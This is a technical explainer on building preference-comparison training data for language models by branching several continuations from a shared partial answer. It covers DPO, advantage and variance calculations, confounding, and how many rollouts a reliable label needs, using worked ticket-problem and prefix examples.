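# Branching from a shared prefix to build preference comparisons

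## Comparing continuations of the same unfinished answer

Branching from a shared prefix is a way to make training data for language models. After a model's initial training, developers commonly refine it on pairs of outputs in which a person or an automatic check has marked one as better. The model usually generates the two outputs independently, so they differ in wording, length, layout and method all at once, and it is unclear which difference led to the mark. A branching method has the model continue in two or more ways from an intermediate point, such as halfway through the solution to a mathematics problem, and compares the continuations. The paired outputs therefore differ only after that point. The same design works for conversations, starting from the dialogue so far, and for software agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser), starting from a saved copy of the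 agent's environment.

### Restarting from a partial answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the tokens before it. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that step-by-step reasoning is generated the same way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out a standard formalisation of this process in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token.

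A program can return a language model to any earlier point in its answer by feeding it the text up to that point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with most reinforcement learning environments, where a program can restart an episode only from the beginning.

A small invented problem will serve to fix the terms. Four friends buy cinema tickets at 12 dollars each, a voucher takes 8 dollars off the bill, and they split the rest equally. How much does each pay? The answer is 10 dollars. Suppose the model has written one line, "Four tickets cost 48 dollars." The problem and that line together form the *prefix*, everything fixed before the branch. A *step* is a unit of reasoning or action, here one line of the solution. Suppose also that the model only ever continues in one of two ways:

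- Step A: "The voucher leaves 48 − 8 = 40 dollars to pay."
- Step B: "The voucher takes 8 dollars off each ticket, which leaves 48 − 32 = 16 dollars to pay."

A and B are *siblings*, alternative next steps from the same prefix, and the end of the first line is the *branch point*. A *rollout* is a continuation sampled from a prefix to the end of the answer, where a program can check the result. Suppose that 90% of rollouts after A end in the right answer, compared with 10% after B. The failed rollouts after A leave out the division by four, and the successful ones after B have a later line that corrects the mistake. Suppose also that the model writes A three times out of four.

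The *value* of a prefix, V(s), is the probability of success when a given model continues from it, or the expected reward where the outcome is more than pass or fail. Here V(s) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected result of taking step a at prefix s and letting the model carry on from there: 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Since appending text involves no chance, and since the reward comes only at the end, Q(s, a) is simply the value of the longer prefix. The *advantage* of a step is the difference,

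A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which gives +0.2 for step A and −0.6 for step B. The good step earns the smaller number because the model usually takes it anyway, so it improves little on the model's average. The gap between the siblings is 0.8 however often the model picks each one, and a comparison between siblings depends on that gap. All of these quantities belong to a particular model as well as to a text. A stronger model would recover from B more often.

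Nobody knows the true values in practice, so Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate them by sampling K rollouts from a prefix and averaging their rewards. This estimate is right on average for any K, but it is noisy when K is small, and scoring many prefixes takes a lot of compute. Using such estimates on a set of competition mathematics problems, they found that most steps have an advantage near zero. In one solution they show, every rollout succeeds after a single decisive step. A branch point chosen at random will therefore often yield siblings of similar value. Step size also matters. *TPPO* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, samples continuations at fixed fractions of an answer and measures the change in value from one point to the next. This gives only the net change over each stretch of text, so a mistake and its correction within the same stretch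 can cancel out.

### From preferences to a training loss

A *preference pair* consists of two outputs and a record of which one is better. To learn from such records one needs an assumption about how they arise, and nearly all the methods in this field use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every output y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

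P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

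The assumption is convenient but sometimes false. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that if raters prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no assignment of rewards can reproduce their choices. The formula also implies that raters stop making mistakes when the gap in reward is large, but tired or careless people still make them. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

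The older way to use these preferences is to fit a reward model to them and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), the standard version must hold four models in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a model that predicts values. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the model being trained and the reference copy.

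Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the same goal, which is high reward without drifting far from the reference model. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

π\*(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here πref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives output y after x, β is a positive number that sets the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both outputs of a pair, so it drops out of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the model in training, πθ, in place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss:

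L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[πθ(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[πθ(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x)] ) ].

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable weights of the model in training, y⁺ for the preferred output, y⁻ for the rejected one, and E for the average over all pairs in the dataset; logarithms are natural. Training usually begins with πθ equal to πref, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

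### Whole-answer pairs and branched pairs

In the DPO recipe just described, the model produces two complete answers to the same prompt, called a *whole-answer pair*, and a person picks one. For the ticket problem, one answer might compute the bill, apply the voucher correctly and stop after three short lines. The other might start from the price per person, set out the work in a table, misread the voucher and end with a paragraph of advice about cinemas. If a rater marks the first as better, the loss favours everything in it over everything in the second, including its brevity, layout and order of work as well as its correct reading of the voucher.

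Frauen and colleagues describe preference comparisons in terms of causal inference, where the prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment, and the recorded preference is the outcome. They give raters' preference for longer responses as one example of a pattern that a model can learn from human judgments even though it has no bearing on quality. A *confound* here is any difference between the compared outputs, other than the decision under study, that affects which one wins. Such differences may average out over many pairs, but they will not if, for example, correct answers also tend to be shorter.

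A *branched pair* continues one prefix in two ways. In the example, x becomes the problem plus the line about 48 dollars, y⁺ is step A and y⁻ is step B, either alone or followed by the rest of an answer. The loss formula stays the same, and the shared line's probability does not enter the loss because the line is part of x. The reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1, the two log ratios are 0.18 and −0.92, their difference is 1.10, and with β = 0.1 the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.640.

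Is it legitimate to apply DPO to a fragment? In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues rederive the loss token by token under two assumptions: both sequences start at the same state, and both run to the end of the answer. The branch point can play the part of the common start. Siblings cut off after one step break the other assumption, but the same mathematics shows what the loss then means. For the ideal model, β times the log ratio of a step equals the reward collected during it, plus the value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state it left. The siblings left the same state, so that last term cancels. A label on two bare steps should therefore reflect where each step leads, and a judgement of how well each line reads on its own may be a poor substitute. (The value in this derivation is that of the ideal model, whereas rollouts measure the value under whichever model produced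 them.)

### Earlier comparisons from a common state

The idea is older than large language models. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for simulated tasks by comparing actions two at a time. Their algorithm tries two actions from the same state, following the current policy to the end after each, and repeats both trials to allow for chance. If one action does clearly better, the algorithm records a preference for it in that state. A model trained on these records learns to rank the available actions and becomes the policy for the next round.

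One reason for comparing actions in pairs was to use more of the sampled data. An earlier method kept a state for training only if one action beat all the others in a statistical test. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible actions, that rule could use 27% of the sampled states, while pairwise comparison could use 78%, because two actions can differ clearly even when no single action clearly beats the others. The other reason was that numerical rewards can be arbitrary. In a simulated cancer treatment, earlier researchers had scored a patient's death as −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead preferred one course of treatment to another if the patient survived only under the first. If the patient survived under both, they preferred the first if it did at least as well on both toxicity and tumour size. They left the remaining cases unranked.

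Those preferences came from simulated outcomes, without a human judge. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli designed a similar comparison, in which an expert sees two short runs from the same state and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. The expert in their experiments was also a program. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long, but did not require the clips to start from the same state because they did not assume they could reset the environment to an arbitrary state. They acknowledged that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", yet about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. A common start is therefore not necessary for learning from preferences, and is worth using only if it helps the learner learn more from each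 comparison or learn fewer wrong things.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two candidate replies at each of the model's turns. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, and each conversation yielded about four comparisons. Each comparison is a branched pair whose shared prefix is the dialogue so far, but the branches are whole replies, with all the differences in length and style that whole replies have. Workers who were probing for harmful behaviour picked the more harmful reply, which steered those conversations in a harmful direction. The researchers believed that this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

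### Four design choices

Every method of this kind must specify where to branch, how to generate the continuations, how to label them, and what loss to train on.

Possible branch points include the end of each line, the first mistake in a failed solution, and a single token where the model could easily have continued differently. Branching at the end of the prompt, the earliest possible point, produces a pair of whole answers. There are also different ways to divide an answer into steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that score individual tokens, systems that merge neighbouring steps, and one that places the divisions according to the model's confidence.

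Sibling continuations can come from sampling the same model again, using a different model, making a deliberate edit, or running a tree search that keeps many partial answers open. If different models or people wrote the two siblings, the continuations can still differ in style even though the prefix is identical.

Labels can come from people, from another model acting as judge, or from rollouts, and these sources do not all measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues distinguish a step's correctness from its value, which is its contribution to reaching the right final answer, and note that a logically correct step need not make success more likely. In the ticket problem, a line that correctly restates the price of a ticket may leave the chance of success at 0.70. A judge checking for correctness would accept that line, while rollouts would give it an advantage of zero.

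Many methods apply DPO, either to the siblings alone or to the siblings and everything that follows them. Others fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model with reinforcement learning. This choice determines which tokens receive credit. If the loss covers two full continuations, every word after the branch point counts towards the comparison, including words that had nothing to do with the voucher.

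## What a shared prefix holds fixed and what it leaves free

When an attempt at a long task succeeds, a particular step in the middle may have contributed little. The model may have started well or been lucky later. Comparing continuations of a single prefix removes the influence of the start but not that of later luck.

An invented example puts numbers on this. Half of a model's attempts at some task reach a good prefix and half reach a bad one. From either prefix the model takes step *a* or step *b* with equal probability and then carries on to the end. The chances of success are:

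| Prefix | After step a | After step b | Value of the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Step a is better than step b by 0.2 at both prefixes, so its advantage is +0.1 and step b's is −0.1. The model succeeds in half of all attempts.

### The three parts of a result

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the result of an attempt into three terms. Let R be the reward for one attempt (here 1 or 0), μ the average reward over all attempts at the task, s the prefix that the attempt reached, and a the step it took there. Then

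R − μ = [R − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − μ].

Q(s, a) and V(s) cancel out, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is downstream chance, or how much better or worse the attempt turned out than expected after that step. It averages zero for any given prefix and step. The second bracket is the advantage of the step. The third is an upstream state effect, or how much better the prefix was than a typical one before the model took the step.

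An attempt that reaches the good prefix, takes step b and succeeds has a reward 0.5 above average. This is the sum of +0.3 from upstream, −0.1 from step b and +0.3 from later luck. A training method that credits every step with R − μ will therefore reward b, even though it is the worse step. Measuring the result against V(s) = 0.8 instead of μ removes the upstream term and reduces the credit for b from 0.5 to 0.2. The credit is still positive because it includes the later luck.

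Many reinforcement learning methods for language models compare attempts that have passed through different states. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), for example, samples G attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Li and colleagues show that the expected score of a step then contains an extra term, (G − 1)/G × (V(s) − μ), that does not depend on the step. With eight attempts, this term is 0.26 at the good prefix, three times the contribution of the advantage. If all the attempts continue the same prefix, the extra term is zero.

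Li and colleagues call this term a bias, and it is one for anybody trying to measure the advantage of a step. It does not follow that reinforcement learning from independent attempts favours the wrong steps on average. The upstream term is the same whichever step the model takes from s, and the probabilities of the possible steps always sum to one. Over many attempts its effects on the different steps cancel:

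Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where π(a | s) is the model's probability of taking step a at s and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. For a model that learns from its own fresh attempts, the upstream term is a source of noise. It can do worse damage in a fixed set of preference pairs.

### How much noise the shared prefix removes

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, calculate the size of this noise. They sample K continuations of a prefix, with rewards R₁ to R_K, and score each one against the average of the others:

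Âₖ = Rₖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} Rⱼ.

This *leave-one-out* score is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. If sibling k took step a, its expected reward is Q(s, a) by definition. The other siblings' steps were sampled from the same model, independently of k, so their expected average reward is V(s). The expected score is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage. Including sibling k in its own baseline would multiply the score by (K − 1)/K.

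The proof requires every sibling to be an independent draw from the model. If a method forces one sibling to take step a and the other step b, the score for a averages 0.2. This is the gap between the two steps, which is what a preference pair needs, but the advantage of a is only 0.1.

The second result uses the law of total variance, which divides the spread of the rewards into two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | s)] + Var(V(s)).

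The first part is the spread that remains once the prefix is fixed, averaged over prefixes. The second is the spread of the prefix values. In the example, the total is 0.25, of which 0.16 arises after the prefix and 0.09 comes from the difference between good and bad prefixes.

Subtracting the average of K − 1 independent rewards from another reward, when each has variance σ², gives a variance of σ² + σ²/(K − 1), or σ² × K/(K − 1). For independent attempts, σ² is the whole of Var(R). For siblings it is only Var(R | s), and since the leave-one-out score averages zero at every prefix, the differences between prefixes add nothing back. Hence

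Var(independent attempts) − Var(siblings) = K/(K − 1) × Var(V(s)).

In the example, sharing a prefix reduces the variance from 0.50 to 0.32 with two continuations and from 0.29 to 0.18 with eight. Both reductions are 36% because prefixes account for 36% of the variance in rewards. If all prefixes had the same expected reward, sharing one would not reduce the variance.

He et al. also derive a corollary titled "Deeper branches help more", which says that moving the branch point later never raises the variance, since the longer prefix already accounts for more of the outcome. But low variance alone does not make a comparison useful. If the branch point is near the end of an answer whose outcome is already settled, all siblings receive the same reward, so the variance and every advantage are zero. The theorem also covers only a single score at a single branch point. It does not account for the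 loss of variety when K siblings share one prefix instead of K independent attempts visiting up to K different ones.

### Noise and confounding

Preference data drawn from checked outcomes usually consist of pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed, because two successes or two failures give no label. There are several ways to obtain such a pair with step a on one side and step b on the other, and they lead to very different conclusions about the two steps:

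| How the pairs arise | Only a succeeds | Only b succeeds | Share of labelled pairs won by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps follow the same prefix | 0.27 | 0.07 | 79% |
| Each step follows an independently drawn prefix | 0.36 | 0.16 | 69% |
| a follows only bad prefixes, b only good ones | 0.09 | 0.49 | 16% |

In the top row, after a good prefix, a succeeds and b fails with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while b succeeds and a fails with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. A bad prefix happens to give the same two probabilities.

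Independent prefixes add noise because one step may get a better start than the other, but a and b get this advantage equally often. Across all pairs, labelled or not, a succeeds at a rate of 0.6 and b at 0.4, so the true gap of 0.2 is unchanged. Estimating that gap as precisely as with shared prefixes takes 1.6 times as many pairs. However, a wins 69% of labelled pairs with independent prefixes and 79% with shared ones, and extra data will not remove this difference. In the Bradley-Terry model, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 0.81 and 1.35. A reward model that ignored the prefix would rank the steps correctly but understate how much better a is.

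The bottom row is an example of confounding. The apparent gap is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, made up of +0.2 from the steps and −0.6 from the prefixes. More data of this kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the error. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that choose a model for each query. If the system sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may look worse than the smaller one in a direct comparison of logged results.

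A similar problem could easily arise in a model's own answers if the model double-checks its arithmetic mainly when its earlier work is muddled. Double-checking would then appear in many failed attempts, and a learner might wrongly assign it a harmful effect, even though the labels correctly mark those answers as worse overall. In the extreme case in the table, a statistical adjustment for the prefix could not fix this, because the data contain no example of step a after a good prefix.

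Taking both steps from every prefix removes this confound. Step a then wins 79% of the labelled pairs whatever the mixture of good and bad prefixes, because it wins the same share at each. (A rule that keeps or discards branches according to their results can introduce a new bias.)

### Shared tokens in the DPO loss

The DPO loss for a branched pair treats the shared text as part of the prompt. A trainer might instead leave it at the start of both answers, and one might expect the long stretch of identical text to weaken the training signal. It makes no difference. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the quantity inside the loss, called the margin, token by token:

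m = β [ Σₜ ℓₜ⁺ − Σₜ ℓₜ⁻ ], with ℓₜ = log πθ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log πref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

Here y₍<t₎ denotes the answer's tokens before position t. Up to the branch point, both answers have the same token at each position, preceded by the same text, so ℓₜ⁺ and ℓₜ⁻ are equal and their difference is zero. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradients also cancel, so the model update is the same under either arrangement.

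The cancellation stops at the first token where the answers differ. After that, even a token that appears in both answers follows different text in each, so its two terms are generally unequal. Fodeh and colleagues train models to extract structured records from documents. Their preferred and rejected outputs may differ in a single label but share all their brackets and field names. The punctuation after that label still takes up part of the update, which they call gradient dilution.

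Suppose two answers are each 300 tokens long. If the model wrote them independently, the DPO margin usually contains 600 terms that do not cancel. If they share their first 200 tokens, only 200 terms remain. Moving the shared text into the prompt does not change that number, because the shared terms already cancel. Cutting each continuation off after a 30-token step reduces it to 60. Once two answers share a prefix, the only way to narrow the DPO signal further is to drop later tokens.

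An experiment with masking partly fits this reasoning. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took pairs from search trees and masked the shared prefix out of the loss so that the model would concentrate on the parts that differ. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 8.6% to 12.6% on a block-stacking task. It fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on the harder AIME problems and from 78.9% to 77.2% on following instructions in English. The training objective also included a term for imitating the preferred answer, and the shared prefix doesn't cancel in that term. If the mask covered this term too, it would have changed what the model imitated. If it didn't, the differences are probably variation between runs, since a two-point change on the 60 AIME questions amounts to about one question.

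### What can still differ between siblings

*Branch2Skill* (2026), which uses sibling outcomes to revise written guidance for agents, describes siblings as a way to "narrow attribution to the decision made at that depth". Siblings narrow attribution without fully isolating a cause, because the decision includes everything in the step and the outcome depends on more than the decision.

Two agent runs that share the same text may still start from different states. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a sufficient decision state as one that captures everything relevant to what follows, including the state of the environment, the history visible to the model and the number of steps remaining. Two web agents with the same transcript are in different states if one has ten actions left and the other has two. A restored copy of the environment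 might also behave differently from the original, for example if a live website changes between the two runs, but He and colleagues have to assume that it behaves exactly the same.

Even from an identical state, siblings can differ in length, wording and layout as well as in substance. In the ticket problem, one continuation might apply the voucher in six words and another in sixty. If a person or a model judges the continuations, the extra words may influence the verdict directly. If a program checks only the final answer, the extra words can matter only by changing what the model writes next or by making it reach a token limit. Li and colleagues attribute differences between siblings to the agent's action, but they count the agent's whole response in one turn as the action, including its reasoning, phrasing and tool call.

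Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that length remains a practical problem. They selected long, medium or short correct solutions from their trees as the preferred answers for DPO. The model left 28.4% of MATH problems without a usable answer after training on long solutions and 16.2% after training on short ones. On AIME, training on short solutions left more problems unanswered, 60.0% compared with 51.7%. They chose rejected answers that shared the shortest possible prefix with the preferred ones, so most of the text in each pair was free to vary.

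Fixing the length of each step in advance keeps length differences out of the comparison between siblings. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tree in which every branch adds the same number of tokens. Siblings can still differ in style, and a fixed token count can end a step in the middle of a sentence.

Later chance is a larger problem. In the example above, the worse step still wins 21% of labelled pairs from a shared prefix. Zhao and colleagues state that a comparison between two such attempts isolates the causal effect of the step. This holds for the average over many pairs, but a single pair with one run on each side also contains the luck of both runs. Their own theory shows how weak the evidence from one success can be. They prove that repeating a step from a successful continuation of s, instead of sampling a new one, raises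 the chance of success on average by

Var(Q(s, a)) / V(s),

where the variance is over the steps that the model might take. In the example, this gain is 0.05 at the bad prefix and only 0.0125 at the good one. Most continuations of the good prefix succeed anyway, so a success there says little about the step: it raises the probability that the step was a from 50% to 56%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, measured this remaining randomness. They fixed a model's reasoning on mathematics problems and sampled four completions after it. The variance in reward averaged 38.5% of the maximum possible for a pass-or-fail outcome, the same variance as a prefix that succeeds 89% of the time. They also estimated that scoring more prefixes with one completion each leaves a fixed amount of noise in each prefix's score, while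 sampling M completions per prefix reduces the noise roughly in proportion to 1/M. The derivation is approximate and assumes independent samples. Comparing two sibling steps reliably therefore requires several continuations after each, however many siblings there are.

A sibling's value depends on the model that continues from it, so the order of two siblings can reverse when a different model continues. For example, a model that is weak at algebra may succeed more often after a step that lists cases by hand, while a stronger model may succeed more often after a step that sets up an equation. Li and colleagues point out that a strong action can receive zero reward because of errors in later turns, so their algorithm trains the last turn first and works backwards.

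### No information about the prefix itself

The subtraction that removes the upstream effect also removes any information about whether the prefix was good. Adding up the leave-one-out scores of all K siblings gives

Σₖ Âₖ = Σₖ Rₖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ Σ_{j≠k} Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ − Σₖ Rₖ = 0,

because each reward appears in the baselines of K − 1 other siblings. If one of two siblings succeeds, the scores are +1 and −1 whether the prefix was good or bad. In the example, two continuations sampled from the same prefix give one success and one failure 32% of the time at both prefixes. Counting the labelled pairs would not distinguish them either, even though the model is four times as likely to succeed from the good one.

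Because shared tokens cancel in DPO, a branched pair does not directly train the model to make its prefix more or less likely, although the prefix probabilities may still shift since all tokens depend on the same weights. Fodeh and colleagues treat this as a defect in their setting, where the shared tokens come from a correct record and DPO does not help when the model is unsure of them. They therefore add a term that raises the probability of correct tokens in which the model has little confidence.

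To learn to avoid a bad prefix, the model needs either a comparison that starts before the step that led there or a comparison between whole attempts. Zhao and colleagues score ordinary attempts against other attempts at the same task and against past results on related tasks, so a good start counts in an attempt's favour. But when they create a branch by inserting a step from a successful attempt, they score the new attempt only by how its outcome differs from its sibling's.

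He and colleagues instead pass the sibling score back along the prefix, multiplied by 0.95 for each step of distance. Their variance proof relies on this score averaging zero at any given prefix, which means that on average it does not distinguish good earlier steps from bad ones. Yet success rates were 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points lower when they stopped passing the score back, and their theory does not explain why.

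## Scoring a branch by sampling continuations from it

A reliable comparison of two siblings needs several rollouts after each. For one candidate step, the procedure is:

1. Feed the model the prefix with the candidate step appended.
2. Sample n rollouts from that point, each independent of the others.
3. Check each result, for example against a known answer, and record 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
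4. Average the n records.

If k of the n rollouts succeed, Q̂ = k/n is the *Monte Carlo estimate* of the action value Q(s, a). The same procedure gives an estimate for the sibling step, and the step with the higher estimate becomes the preferred one in the pair.

### How many rollouts a correct label takes

If the true success rate after a step is q, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimate is

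SE(Q̂) = √( q(1 − q) / n ).

This is largest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero when success or failure is certain. For two siblings with independent rollouts, the standard error of the difference is √( [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / n ). Suppose the better step succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%:

| Rollouts per sibling | Standard error of each estimate | Chance that the worse step looks better |
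|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 21% |
| 16 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 1% |

The last column uses a normal approximation, which in effect splits ties evenly. In an exact calculation with eight rollouts per step, the worse step scores higher in 14% of comparisons and ties in another 14%.

Halving the gap between the siblings' success rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to rank them with the same error rate. For a 1% error rate, each sibling needs about 65 rollouts when the gap is 0.2, about 270 when it is 0.1 and more than 1,000 when it is 0.05. The two steps in the ticket problem have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so four rollouts each would almost never put them in the wrong order.

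Easy cases may be rare, since most steps have an advantage near zero. If two steps both succeed exactly half the time, eight rollouts each will still produce a winner in 80% of comparisons, and that label is pure noise. Requiring a lead of at least four successes reduces this to 8%. For the siblings at 0.6 and 0.4, the same rule leaves only 3% of labels wrong but discards 83% of the pairs. (Any such rule selects data by its measured outcome, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the winner's value.)

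The same problem arose in backgammon programs decades ago. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), a 1996 study that appeared online in 2025, a program chose each move by playing the candidates out to the end of the game many times, with different dice each time and a fixed player making the decisions for both sides. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by only about 0.01 points on a scale where an ordinary win counts as 1. Tesauro and Galperin estimate that finding the best one takes 10,000 or more trials per move. That is a minimum, because in an even game that ends at +1 or −1, the average of 10,000 trials has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the gap between the moves.

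Dropping moves that were unlikely to turn out best, and moves so close in value to the leading one that the choice hardly mattered, reduced the trials per decision from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands. For slower players, each trial stopped after a few turns and used a neural network's estimate of the position reached. This cut the computation by at least a factor of ten, but any bias in the estimates carried over into the result.

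Another way to reduce the noise is to use the same sequence of random numbers when sampling continuations from both candidates. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which describes a reinforcement learning method that can restart simulated tasks from chosen states, recommends doing this for the rollouts of every action. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so random effects that move both results in the same direction cancel out. In backgammon, this would mean using the same dice rolls after each candidate move. It probably helps less with language models, because after two different steps the same random numbers soon select unrelated words.

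Scoring whole answers this way takes a lot of computation. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ten-step answer with eight rollouts per step, which takes 80 rollouts. Search methods can reduce the computation by reusing rollouts for several prefixes. Even without such savings, the extra rollouts can shorten training overall. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine rollouts per prefix in reinforcement learning and compared this with PPO, a standard method that predicts values with a separate network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO, but the model needed fewer rounds and reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times as fast.

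That result does not show that nine rollouts are enough for preference pairs. Reinforcement learning uses the size of each estimated advantage, so a small lead causes a small update. But an ordinary preference pair records only which side won, so a branch that leads by one success in eight rollouts gets the same label as one that leads by seven.

### Measuring 600 prefixes

The training method in *ExTra* (Hu, Jia et al., 2026) restarts hard problems from partial answers, so it needs a way to recognise promising prefixes without sampling many continuations from each. To look for one, Hu, Jia and colleagues took 22 difficult competition problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only some of the time. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they cut every answer at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of its steps. After filtering and balancing, 600 prefixes remained. They sampled 16 continuations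 from each, 9,600 in all, and used the share of correct results as the prefix's value.

They then compared 21 candidate measures with these values by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Their main statistic is the correlation within each problem, averaged over problems. Pooling all 600 prefixes would mix the quality of a prefix with the difficulty of its problem, since even a mediocre prefix of an easy problem usually leads to success. For example, similarity in meaning to the reference solution had a correlation of +0.100 with value in the pooled data but −0.011 within problems, so it didn't help in choosing between prefixes of the same problem.

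The best measure was the model's average uncertainty about the next token while writing the prefix. Its correlation with value within problems was −0.229, so prefixes written with less uncertainty tended to have higher value. Hu and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to noise in the estimated values. With 16 rollouts, the standard error of each estimate can reach 0.125, which would weaken the observed correlation even for a good measure.

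Even within a problem, the prefixes came from different answers and different depths, so this comparison is looser than one between siblings.

### A value for one model

The estimate measures a step's value for the model that continues from it, not its correctness, so it can be too high for a wrong step or too low for a correct one.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of error. Both come from a *process reward model*, a model that scores the individual steps of a solution, trained on labels from rollouts. The reward model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. Training on rollouts can lead to high scores for such steps because the model that continues the solution may correct the mistake. In another solution, the reward model gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion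 of the base-3 number 212 into 23. A correct step can get a low score if the model that continues from it often makes mistakes later.

Ding and colleagues measured both errors with four models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. They sampled eight rollouts from each step. When a model rarely solved a problem, its rollouts tended to place the first mistake too early, because the model failed even from a correct prefix. The strongest model tended to place it too late on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake. The labels were most accurate on problems that the model solved often.

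To correct for the model's ability, Ding and colleagues divide each step's estimate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. This makes scores from different models more comparable. The correction is less useful for branched pairs, because dividing both siblings' scores by the same number cannot change their order, and the cap can turn a difference into a tie.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the strongest available model often gives uninformative estimates. A model that can solve the problem from anywhere succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak model fails after both. A strong model will also succeed after a step that only restates the question, so that step gets the same score as one that makes progress.

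One recommendation is to sample continuations from a model whose success depends on the step being scored. One option is to treat K attempts by the same model as a single trial that succeeds if any attempt does, which turns a success rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For sibling steps with success rates of 0.15 and 0.05, four attempts per trial widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.29. With 64 attempts, the gap shrinks to 0.04 because both steps nearly always succeed. The label then measures the chance of success in several attempts instead of one. Grouping attempts does not save sampling, since a trial with four attempts requires four times as many continuations.

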